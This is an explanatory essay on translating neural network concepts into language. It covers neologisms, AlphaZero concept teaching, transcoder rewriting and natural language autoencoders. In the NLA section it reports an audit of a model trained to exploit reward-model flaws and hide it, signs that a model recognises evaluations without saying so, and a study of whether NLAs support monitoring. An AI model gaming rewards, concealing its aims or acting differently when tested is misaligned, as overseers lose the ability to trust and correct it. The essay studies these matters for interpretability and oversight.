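1. To translate a concept without loss, we must state conditions, in other words, that all and only its instances meet.
2. Concepts such as *game* and *chair* have no such conditions.
3. A classifier that has learned to recognise chairs has learned a concept at least as irregular as ours.

It would follow that nobody can translate such a classifier into ordinary language without loss.

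People have looked for short lists of conditions that every instance must meet and haven't found them, but this doesn't show that no conditions exist. Other kinds of rule can describe a family resemblance quite well. Rosch and Mervis used a weighted sum, like the rules inside a neural network. They gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it, then added up the weights for each item. McCluskey thought people were confused when they argued that deep learning can't be close to human-level AI because philosophers have made little progress on concepts for centuries. He was fairly confident that concepts were no longer a major obstacle to machine learning, and classifiers have proved him right by recognising chairs without a definition. But this doesn't help the translator, who wanted to replace the weighted sum with something people could say.

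The premise about irregularity is true only of good classifiers. Freiesleben mentions a network that may tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. "It outputs 'wolf' if there is snow" could be a nearly complete translation of such a network. A classifier that uses a crude shortcut may be much easier to put into words than one that classifies as people do.

The weakest premise is that a translation has to be a definition. A German dictionary can translate *Stuhl* as just "chair" because the reader already knows what a chair is. Definitions depend on such knowledge too. Freiesleben gives the example of defining a tree as something wooden with a stem and roots, and notes that this requires more basic concepts. Eventually we reach words that the reader understands without a definition. Wittgenstein thought we could explain what a game is by describing some games and adding that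 these, and similar things, are games.

If a classifier and its audience agreed exactly about which objects are chairs, "It accepts chairs" would be a lossless translation in three words. This doesn't conflict with the counting argument, which applies to an audience that knows nothing about the classifier beforehand. An audience that already has 4,096 concepts needs only 12 bits to learn which one we mean. The translator doesn't have to put the rest of the information into words, because the audience already has it.

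But the agreement has to be complete. If a classifier agrees with us about 99% of a million photographs, the description "It accepts chairs" is wrong about the other 10,000. People are especially likely to want an explanation when a decision surprises them, and in those cases the classifier may have departed from the concept they have in mind.

How often a network's concepts match ours seems to vary. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many strong correspondences between its internal states and human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Freiesleben reviews evidence on both sides and thinks networks probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts. The non-human ones include image textures that help predict what an image shows but that people don't use.

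Even between human languages, a word doesn't always have an equivalent. In a talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) described the Korean word *jeong* as something between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. She said that conveying what it truly means would require telling her listeners a lot about Korean culture. Her description in ordinary English gives an outsider a fair idea of *jeong*, but it would not let them identify every case of it as a Korean speaker would.

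### New words for what a network has learned

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim of Google DeepMind propose inventing words for concepts that language has no words for. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and they expect even a familiar-looking concept to turn out different on inspection. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would label it "sentiment" with a small *m* for "machine", to remind researchers that it may differ from human sentiment in ways they haven't discovered.

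A useful new word can't be too specific or too general. People would almost never use a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" conveys very little. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim see the same problem in research on networks. A record of every calculation is too detailed to reuse, and a list of inputs and outputs doesn't contain enough information to predict what the network will do next.

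They also discuss the objection that existing words are sufficient, and they concede much of it. They agree that natural language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps only at great length. They object that this would be inconvenient. Without the word "house", we would have to describe one every time, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good case for new words, but it doesn't show that a lossless translation is impossible. They also doubt that larger models will come to share all our concepts, since a system that outperforms people has presumably learned things that people haven't.

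A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. To use the technique, a researcher adds an invented word to the model's vocabulary and puts it into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". Training then adjusts only the new word's embedding until requests containing the word produce the desired kind of answer. All the other parameters stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before on requests that don't contain the word.

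Two of the three trial words conveyed human concepts to the model, one for answers of a given length and one for variety. The third was meant to convey one of the model's concepts to people. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had Gemma, a Google language model, score its own answers, and then trained a word for "good" on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for extremely "not good" answers. The difference is modest, though Gemma strongly tends to give a 4 whatever the answer. They could report what they learned about Gemma's scoring in ordinary English, mainly that it favored effusive answers and often gave refusals the lowest scores.

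The follow-up experiments came closer to testing a translation. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma-3-4B-IT seven new words for traits such as flattery and incorrectness, using 2,100 examples for each word. They then asked the model what the words meant, though they had trained it only on answers that showed the traits, not on descriptions of the words.

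For each word, the team asked Gemma a dozen questions and had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the answers into one English description. They also asked Gemma for one-word synonyms. To check these translations, they replaced the new word in the request with each one and measured how much of the trained behaviour it produced. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the level in the training examples.

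| Trait | New word | Long English description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions did much better than the synonyms and almost as well as the new words, scoring only nine percentage points lower. But the average understates how inaccurate individual descriptions were, because mistranslations in opposite directions partly cancel out. The description of the "like" word missed most of the behaviour, while the description of the wrong-answer word produced more of the behaviour than the training examples had.

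Each score also measures only one trait, so two different styles of answer could score the same. The description of the wrong-answer word was an instruction to be either "overtly enthusiastic and slightly confused" or brief and unhelpful, and to often answer with a random word. This made Gemma's answers worse, but a reader would probably not guess from it that the original word meant "incorrect". The experiment measured how the English description affected a model's answers and did not test what people could learn from it.

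Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had trained a word to produce single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, its list included "lack", so in an informal experiment they asked for "a lack answer". The average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it shortens these models' answers but doesn't mean brevity to people. A translation that uses "lack" this way contains only English words but fails the requirement that they have their usual senses. The text that natural language autoencoders produce could fail in the same way.

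### Teaching chess concepts without naming them

Another way to convey a concept is to show people examples until they can apply it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes simulation tests for people learning machine concepts. A machine concept is any property whose value for each input depends on some function of the machine. These concepts range from familiar ones, such as whether the machine refuses to answer, to foreign ones, such as a superhuman chess strategy.

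Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach human champions chess ideas that AlphaZero had and people didn't. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores possible continuations of the game. The team compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had also considered. They looked for a list of numbers, one for each entry in the program's activation. They multiplied each entry by its number and added up the results, and the total had to be higher along the preferred continuation than along the worse ones. Of the lists that met this condition, the team chose the one whose absolute values had the smallest sum, which tends to leave most of the numbers at zero.

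They treated each list as a candidate concept and kept it only if it was teachable. For each candidate, they collected chess positions that exemplified it and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same move as the final version in such positions. They then tested that earlier version on positions it hadn't seen. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining list better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. They discarded the 27.1% of remaining candidates that failed this check for novelty.

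The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles that covered three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study, on new puzzles |
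|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

These are impressive gains for players of this strength. Kim, who took part in the study, says their coaches may spend weeks, months or even years teaching them one new thing. It is less clear that the players learned the particular concepts, because they may have learned only to look for the sort of surprising move that AlphaZero tends to play. When the students were computer programs, Schut and colleagues checked for this by training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those improved much less. They report no such comparison for the grandmasters. They accept that such priming may explain some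 of the grandmasters' improvement, and they present the study only as a proof of concept.

The grandmasters never saw names or descriptions for the concepts. In a puzzle illustrating one concept, the natural move was to bring a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to that square. A few moves later it gave up its queen for two less valuable pieces. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They warn that this description may not capture the concept's full depth and admit that it isn't immediately clear exactly what its examples have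 in common.

So the grandmaster improved at applying a concept that the researchers could describe only loosely, much as people recognise chairs without being able to define them. This replaces McCluskey's goal rather than meeting it, because he described a translation into language that people already have, whereas new words and chess lessons give people new concepts. Once players have fully learned a concept, someone can name it, and they will learn as much from the name as we do from "It accepts chairs", but for everyone else it will be only a label. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, and the study tested only whether the grandmasters could use theirs.

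The champions also didn't learn to use the concepts without loss, since after studying they still disagreed with AlphaZero on 27 of 51 puzzles. Their study time was fixed, and more of it might have helped. But Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they suspected that only people at the frontier of chess knowledge could learn such concepts, and they think others might need a different kind of teaching.

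## Experiments that put a network's internal states into English

Schut and colleagues taught chess concepts without naming them. Other researchers have tried to describe a network's internal states in English, mostly for language models. A language model is a classifier with unusually many categories. It reads a passage and picks the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. To do this, it computes an activation at every layer for every token, and the researchers want to put those activations into words.

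### Running a layer on its labels

The GPT-2 neuron labels described earlier came from Bills and colleagues (2023), who automated the labeling of neurons, which people had done by hand. A language model read passages in which a neuron was especially active and wrote a label for what the passages had in common. Even if a label predicts one neuron's activity well, this doesn't show that a whole set of labels could replace the neurons in the network.

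In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) of the research group EleutherAI tried to do this with a whole set of labels. They used the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a language model with only 160 million parameters. They first trained a transcoder to imitate the layer's feedforward block, whose units are much like those in the parole network. A transcoder is the kind of substitute that Lindsey and colleagues used in the Dallas experiment. This one has 32,768 features, and exactly 32 of them are active on any token.

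A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of each feature from passages in which it was active. Normally the transcoder computes which features are active. Paulo and Belrose instead had another language model, Llama 3 8B, read a feature's description and a passage and rate from zero to ten how active the feature should be on the last token. They fed the 32 strongest features back into Pythia and measured how much worse it became at predicting the next token.

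The transcoder alone reduced Pythia to about the level it had reached after a quarter of its training. Using the English descriptions to choose the features reduced it further, to the level it had reached after 10–15%. Setting the block's output to zero did about as much damage as using the descriptions, so a simulator that ignored every description and rated every feature inactive would have done only slightly worse.

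The main problem was that Llama marked too many inactive features as active. With 32 active features and 32,736 inactive ones, even a 1% error rate on the inactive features would produce 327 false alarms, about ten times the number of active features. Llama's actual error rate on them was about 20%, which gives around 6,500 false alarms. Paulo and Belrose therefore adjusted the ratings for each feature so that, over many passages, they had the same spread of values as the feature's real activity. Since a real feature is nearly always inactive, this removed most of the false alarms, but it also removed many features that Llama had correctly marked as active. The figure of 10–15% includes this correction, and without it Pythia performed as if it had barely been trained.

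Setting a component's output to zero is a weak baseline. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zeroing as harsher than substituting the component's average output, because it can give later layers input unlike anything they normally receive. The English version may therefore have done worse than the average output would have.

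However, Paulo and Belrose tested only single-sentence descriptions and used a fairly small simulator to read them. The rewritten model did beat the zeroed one when they fitted the correction to the real distribution of activity rather than an estimate. They expect a larger sample to have the same effect, but 10,000 passages already took 327 million predictions. The experiment shows that these descriptions weren't specific enough, but not whether longer ones would be.

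Even complete success would have translated only half of the block into English, because the descriptions covered when each feature is active but left what it adds to the layer's output as a list of numbers.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder generates a new text for each activation, whereas a fixed label has to cover every passage in which a feature is active. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to several Claude models.

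The researchers start with two copies of the model under study. They prompt one copy, the verbalizer, to describe an activation, which they insert into the prompt where the numbers representing a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages about the activation. The other copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It turns the verbalizer's text back into a list of numbers as long as the activation.

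Untrained copies can't do this, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore give both copies some initial training. They cut off ordinary texts at random points, record the model's activation at each cut, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. So the verbalizer first learns to reproduce guesses that Claude made from the text, without access to the activations.

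The verbalizer and reconstructor are then trained together. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each description into an activation. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the result is to the original, and the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to make better guesses. The reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. A separate penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it would have written just after the warm start. Without the warm start, some early runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving.

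The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from each activation to its reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance from each activation to the mean activation)

Suppose an activation is a single number, which is 0, 2 and 4 for three inputs. The mean is 2, and the squared distances from it are 4, 0 and 4, which average 8/3. If the reconstructor outputs 1, 2 and 3, its squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, which average 2/3. The FVE is 1 − (2/3)/(8/3) = 0.75. A reconstructor that always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

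The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Because the formula squares the distances, these scores make the errors look a little smaller than they are. At an FVE of 0.6, the typical error is 63% as large as the error from always answering with the mean, and at 0.8 it is 45% as large.

The result is still striking for so little text. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that several later studies used, consists of 3,584 numbers, or 57,344 bits at 16 bits each. At the 12 bits per word allowed in the counting argument, 150 words hold at most 1,800 bits. The method can work only because real activations follow patterns, as real classifiers do.

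Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had found that "lack" could mean brevity to a language model, and a verbalizer and reconstructor that train together might develop many words with such unusual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information the reconstructor uses doesn't seem to depend on the exact wording.

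### Changing a rhyme and auditing a model

Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches the end of a couplet's first line, it already has active features for words that could end the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same example with Claude Opus 4.6. The first line ends in "grab it", which the model usually rhymes with "rabbit". The NLA's text for the line break mentioned a rabbit.

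To test this by intervention, they edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the scaled difference to the model's real activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". The method succeeded about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one comparing hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

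Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It did in Haiku 3.5, where the experiment used a layer already known to matter for rhyme planning. The rebuilt activation may have lacked something Opus needed, or the plan may have depended on other layers or tokens.

In another test, the researchers told Opus in the prompt that even numbers earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers then edited the NLA's text to describe even numbers as penalised, and the resulting change to the activation produced more odd answers than a random change did. They took this as evidence that the text had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but point out that a representation of the instructions, or a mere disposition towards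 certain outputs, would respond to the edit in the same way.

The explanations have been most useful as sources of hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as though the user were a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they confirmed the cause when they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

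Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an audit whose answer they already knew. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, such as a tendency to give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Another language model, the auditor, had to find out why the target behaved strangely. With an NLA, the auditor could identify the cause without seeing any training data, which it could not do reliably with earlier tools. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found, but it helped the auditor connect them to a common cause. The NLA gave no benefit when the auditor could search just the part of the training data that had taught the target about the flaws.

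This is good evidence that the method is useful, though the case was favourable. The researchers had planted the secret, so they could tell when the auditor was right. They had also made the NLA from copies of the target model, which already contained the knowledge the auditor was looking for. When they applied the same method to a later layer, its output didn't mention the scoring system.

Nobody has such an answer key for whether Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being evaluated. The NLA's texts mentioned an evaluation in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model itself never mentioned one. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that responded to artificial wording or a benchmark's format would change in the same way. The experiments are therefore evidence that some state distinguishes tests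 from ordinary use, but nobody has verified that this state is a belief. Šekrst and Geld think this is the method's central difficulty. Anthropic advises users to confirm an NLA's claims by other means, but these are scarcest for hidden beliefs and aims, which auditors most want to find.

### How many of the claims are true

Some claims are easy to check because they concern the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out such claims from the Opus 4.6 explanations and compare them with the text. Haiku marked 64% of claims about a text's theme as correct, but only 28% of those about particular people, places or works and 24% of those about finer details, such as quotations.

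The false claims were usually related to the truth. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle of the right dynasty, but the passage didn't mention that chronicle. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations for their themes and put little trust in individual details.

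The rate of false claims in the explanations stayed roughly flat throughout training. The researchers had some reason to expect it to fall, because deleting a single true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found a worse trend. The share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support rose as FVE rose. In the NLAs Anthropic released for four open models, this share was between 76% and 93%. These rates can't be compared directly with those for Opus, because the models, texts and automated judges all differed. But none of the measurements suggests that better reconstruction makes the claims more accurate.

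The same explanations contained plenty of usable information. Lek and colleagues gave them to a separate language model that couldn't see the source text. The model picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time and answered questions about the text's topic, grammar and other features with 79–86% accuracy.

One of their examples shows how both results are possible. In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader could still gather that the passage is about somebody's real name. Two of them are also spelled similarly to the correct one.

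Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment on how much the result depends on the warm start. The researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another using summaries in which Claude had been told to make every statement false. After the warm start, the NLA trained on false summaries had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary one. By the end of joint training, their scores were nearly equal, at 0.68 and 0.70, but a judge found only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims accurate. The ordinary NLA's accuracy was also low, having fallen from 21% to 7.6% during joint training.

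In the false summaries, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. Another NLA, trained on only the last paragraph of the normal summaries, which concerns that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The reconstructor may therefore rebuild most of an activation from the correctly named last word and get very little from the other sentences. The false statements may also have been related to the source in regular ways that the reconstructor could learn.

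This experiment used a small model and relatively little training text, and the Opus explanations are clearly more accurate. Even so, two NLAs with almost the same FVE differed tenfold in how often their claims were right, so the FVE alone could not have shown which one was more accurate.

### Picking out an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld distinguish the part of an explanation that identifies an activation from the part that describes what the activation does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, built an experiment around a similar distinction. He observes that training only rewards the reconstructor for getting close to one activation. It never requires the reconstructor to choose which of two rival accounts of the same activation is true, which is what someone monitoring a model has to do.

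He used an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B, with explanations from 40 conversations. To choose between candidate explanations, he used the reconstructor itself to turn each one into an activation, then selected the candidate whose activation was closest in direction to the real one.

The first test compared each explanation with eight explanations of activations from other conversations. The correct explanation did better in all 320 comparisons. In a harder test, the reconstructor matched an explanation to the correct one of 40 activations 95% of the time.

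The next test compared each explanation with a copy in which another language model had changed one claim. For one conversation, for example, it changed "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons, where guessing would win 50%. With 35 usable conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

Denamganaï measured how much different changes to an explanation increased the angle between the reconstructed activation and the true one. Substituting an explanation from another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees on average, while introducing a single false claim increased it by 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as the false claim.

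Unfamiliar wording doesn't seem to explain the failure. When an outside model rewrote whole explanations without changing their meaning, the median rewrite moved the reconstruction 2.1% as far as replacing the explanation with one from another conversation. Shuffling the words of the explanations moved it 15.2% as far. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that the explanations are mostly not written in a private code. However, 5% of the rewrites seriously damaged the reconstruction for no reason that a reader could see.

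The 60.2% from the lineup is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original explanation was true and verified only that the altered claim was absent from the conversation. Lek and colleagues judged 92.6% of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to be contradicted or unsupported. If the rate was similar here, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, and no judge could have picked the true one. The distance measurements don't depend on this assumption, and they better support his conclusion that the reconstructor responds mainly to wording.

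The experiment also used the reconstructor as the judge instead of a person. Denamganaï argues that the reconstructor had an advantage over any human monitor, because it had trained with the verbalizer and could compare each account with the actual activation. A person with access to the conversation could check whether it was about trademarks or copyright. But there is no such record for checking claims about what the model intends, and the experiment didn't test those claims.

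### Attempts to reduce the false claims

Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor must make a single guess. For example, four equally likely activations might point north, south, east and west. A text that narrows them down to east or west is informative, but it earns the verbalizer no extra reward. The average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the best single guess is no closer than before.

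Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text and a copy of the activation blurred with random noise. The reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the blurred copy could be either north or east, a text that rules out north now helps the reconstructor, so the verbalizer earns a reward for it. Training repeats this at many noise levels.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA | Correct answers about the text: ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA |
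|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

False claims fell on all three models and the explanations stayed about as informative, but most claims still lacked support. The improvement comes largely from avoiding the harm done by ordinary training, which raised the share of unsupported claims by up to 11 percentage points. Flow-NLA left that share close to or below its level after the warm start. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may still favour unsupported wording that helps predict the activation.

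An ordinary natural language autoencoder gives its verbalizer the activation from one layer, so it may miss information that the model holds at other layers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B, though the reconstructor still had to rebuild only one of them. The new version was better at revealing words that some models had learned to conceal, and at detecting a concept that the researchers had injected into an early layer. They note that the second result isn't surprising, since the verbalizer could now read layers close to the injection. A separate step, rather than the extra layers, made the verbalizer's claims more accurate.

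For that step, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the explanations with the source text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Fifty rounds of this at the end of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. Applying the same reward throughout training made the verbalizer vague. One source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed it at both UC Berkeley and Loyola in Chicago. The NLA supervised throughout training was more accurate but less informative, calling it an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", at what was likely a university.

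### What these scores count as loss

Paulo and Belrose measured the loss in the network's behaviour as how much worse Pythia predicted the next token. FVE measures loss as the distance between lists of numbers, and even a small distance may affect the output a great deal. Suppose an activation has two entries, whose variances across many inputs are 9 and 1. A text that conveys the first entry exactly and nothing about the second has an FVE of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If the rest of the network uses only the second entry, the text omits everything that affects the decision.

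Training on FVE can also make explanations less useful. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem and whether they reveal the period in which a book was written. Scores on both tests rose for the first hundred rounds and then fell, although the reconstructions kept improving.

Neither kind of score applies to a whole classifier. An NLA describes one activation at one layer for one input, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it can't currently show what algorithm the model uses. Each activation's explanation is around 500 tokens long, so they find it impractical to cover even a single transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens.

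A false text can still carry information to a reader who knows how it goes wrong, just as someone who knows that a clock runs exactly an hour fast can use it to tell the time. The reconstructor learns from thousands of the verbalizer's texts which activations tend to produce which mistakes. If the verbalizer regularly invents a name whenever a passage gives somebody's real one, the invented name is a good clue to the activation, but a person who reads the text in its ordinary sense comes away with the wrong name. A lossless translation must, by definition, use words in their usual senses, and FVE doesn't measure whether a text meets that requirement.

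Rewarding truth directly requires something to check the claims against. Bazzani and Mossing's judge had the source text, so it could penalise an invented university. It could not check claims about the model's inner state, so they instructed it to neither reward nor penalise those claims.

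## Short notation without arbitrary-looking numbers

A formula is easier to check than a text about a model's inner state, because anyone can calculate whether it gives the network's answers. People who dislike a formula usually dislike how it looks. They tend to treat two objections to a formula like the long weighted sum in McCluskey's essay as one: that it has too many terms, and that nobody can say why its first coefficient is 0.79316 rather than 0.8.

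### Length and arbitrariness

A description can be short and still contain an unexplained number. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, but physicists have to measure its constant, about 6.674 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, because they have no theory to derive it from. By contrast, a spam filter that rejects any message containing one of 5,000 listed phrases has no coefficients. Each phrase may have an obvious reason to be there, but the list would fill a booklet.

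A number looks arbitrary if the explanation gives the reader no reason for that value over a slightly different one. The decimals of π never end, but anyone who knows what π is can see why it appears in a formula about circles. Whole numbers can also be arbitrary. In 2016 Courbariaux and colleagues trained image classifiers whose weights were all +1 or −1. Each weight looks ordinary on its own, but there are a great many of them, and nobody can say why a particular one is +1.

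Short notation can also be hard to read. In a forum post, the interpretability researcher Nina gives the example of "minified" JavaScript, which a tool has shortened by removing spacing and replacing meaningful names with single letters. The code works the same way but is much harder to follow.

### When rounding costs little

Precise weights often matter less than people expect. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes studied predictions that add up a few measurements. He put the measurements on a common scale, decided from general knowledge whether each should count for or against, and gave them all equal weight. For graduate students at the University of Illinois, these totals had a correlation of 0.60 with actual grades. Totals using weights fitted to some of the data and tested on the rest had a correlation of 0.57.

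The reason is partly arithmetical. Suppose we add two measurements that each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. If we double the weight on one of them, the new totals have a correlation of 4.5/√21, or about 0.98, with the old ones, so people are ranked in nearly the same order.

Dawes's method needs a few well-chosen measurements, each known in advance to either raise or lower the prediction. Past convictions plausibly make reoffending more likely, but the brightness of one pixel isn't evidence for or against a cat. Equal weights therefore don't help with most image classifiers.

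In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) have a computer search directly for small whole-number weights that minimise the number of errors plus a penalty for each factor used. With Zeng, they later applied this method to the records of released prisoners. One resulting system gives 2 points for being 18 to 24 at release, 2 for five or more prior arrests and 1 for a prior arrest for a misdemeanour. It subtracts 1 point for having no prior arrests and 1 for being 40 or older, and it predicts a new arrest if the total is above 1. A clerk could apply this without a calculator. The system is still somewhat arbitrary, since a prisoner could ask why the cut-off is five arrests and not four.

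Choosing the whole numbers together is better than rounding each parameter separately. For example, rounding each of the parole network's nine parameters to the nearest whole number (with 0.5 rounded up to 1) changes the decision for 95 of 1,000 imaginary prisoners, always from refusal to release. There is one prisoner for each combination of zero to nine convictions, an age from 20 to 69, and a job offer or none.

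Suppose that we instead combine the formulas before rounding. The sum 0.56*c* − 0.53*g* − 0.54*j* + 0.36 gives the network's decision for all 1,000 prisoners, though not always its score. Dividing the sum by 0.54 can't change its sign, and turns the four numbers into about 1.04, −0.98, −1 and 0.67. Rounding these produces the simplified rule from earlier, which refuses parole when convictions plus one exceed age in decades plus one for a job offer. It changes only five decisions:

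| Age | Convictions | Job offer |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2 | No |
| 29 | 2 | No |
| 39 | 3 | No |
| 29 | 3 | Yes |
| 39 | 4 | Yes |

The network releases all five men, but the rule doesn't. All five are a year or two short of 30 or 40, so the errors are concentrated just below those ages. In a prison with many men in their late twenties who have two convictions, rounding would change far more than 0.5% of decisions.

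### When the tidy rule is longer

An explanation's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down in a given notation. To compare an exact rule with an approximate one, we must also count the bits needed to list the approximate rule's exceptions. This is the idea behind the minimum description length principle, which Rissanen proposed in 1978.

The weighted sum and the simplified rule both consist of four numbers in the same arrangement. A two-decimal number between −0.99 and 0.99 fits into 8 bits, so the sum takes 32 bits. A whole number from −5 to 5 fits into 4 bits, so the rule takes 16. But the rule also needs its five exceptions, and picking out one prisoner from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which brings the rule to about 66 bits. That is about twice as many as the sum takes, but far fewer than the 1,000 bits needed for a plain list of the decisions.

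So the shortest rule that reproduces the network's decisions exactly has untidy decimals. If five errors are acceptable, the rule can be both shorter and tidier. Round numbers and brevity conflict here only when the rule must make no errors.

The count also depends on the notation. The length of the shortest description of anything differs between two general programming languages by at most the length of a program that translates from one to the other. This difference hardly matters for a description of a billion bits, but it can change which of two short descriptions is shorter.

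### A network that reduces to a formula

In a few cases, researchers have replaced a network's parameters with a formula and found reasons for most of the formula's numbers. The standard example is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 = 37. The network is a classifier with 113 categories, and its layers contain more than 200,000 parameters.

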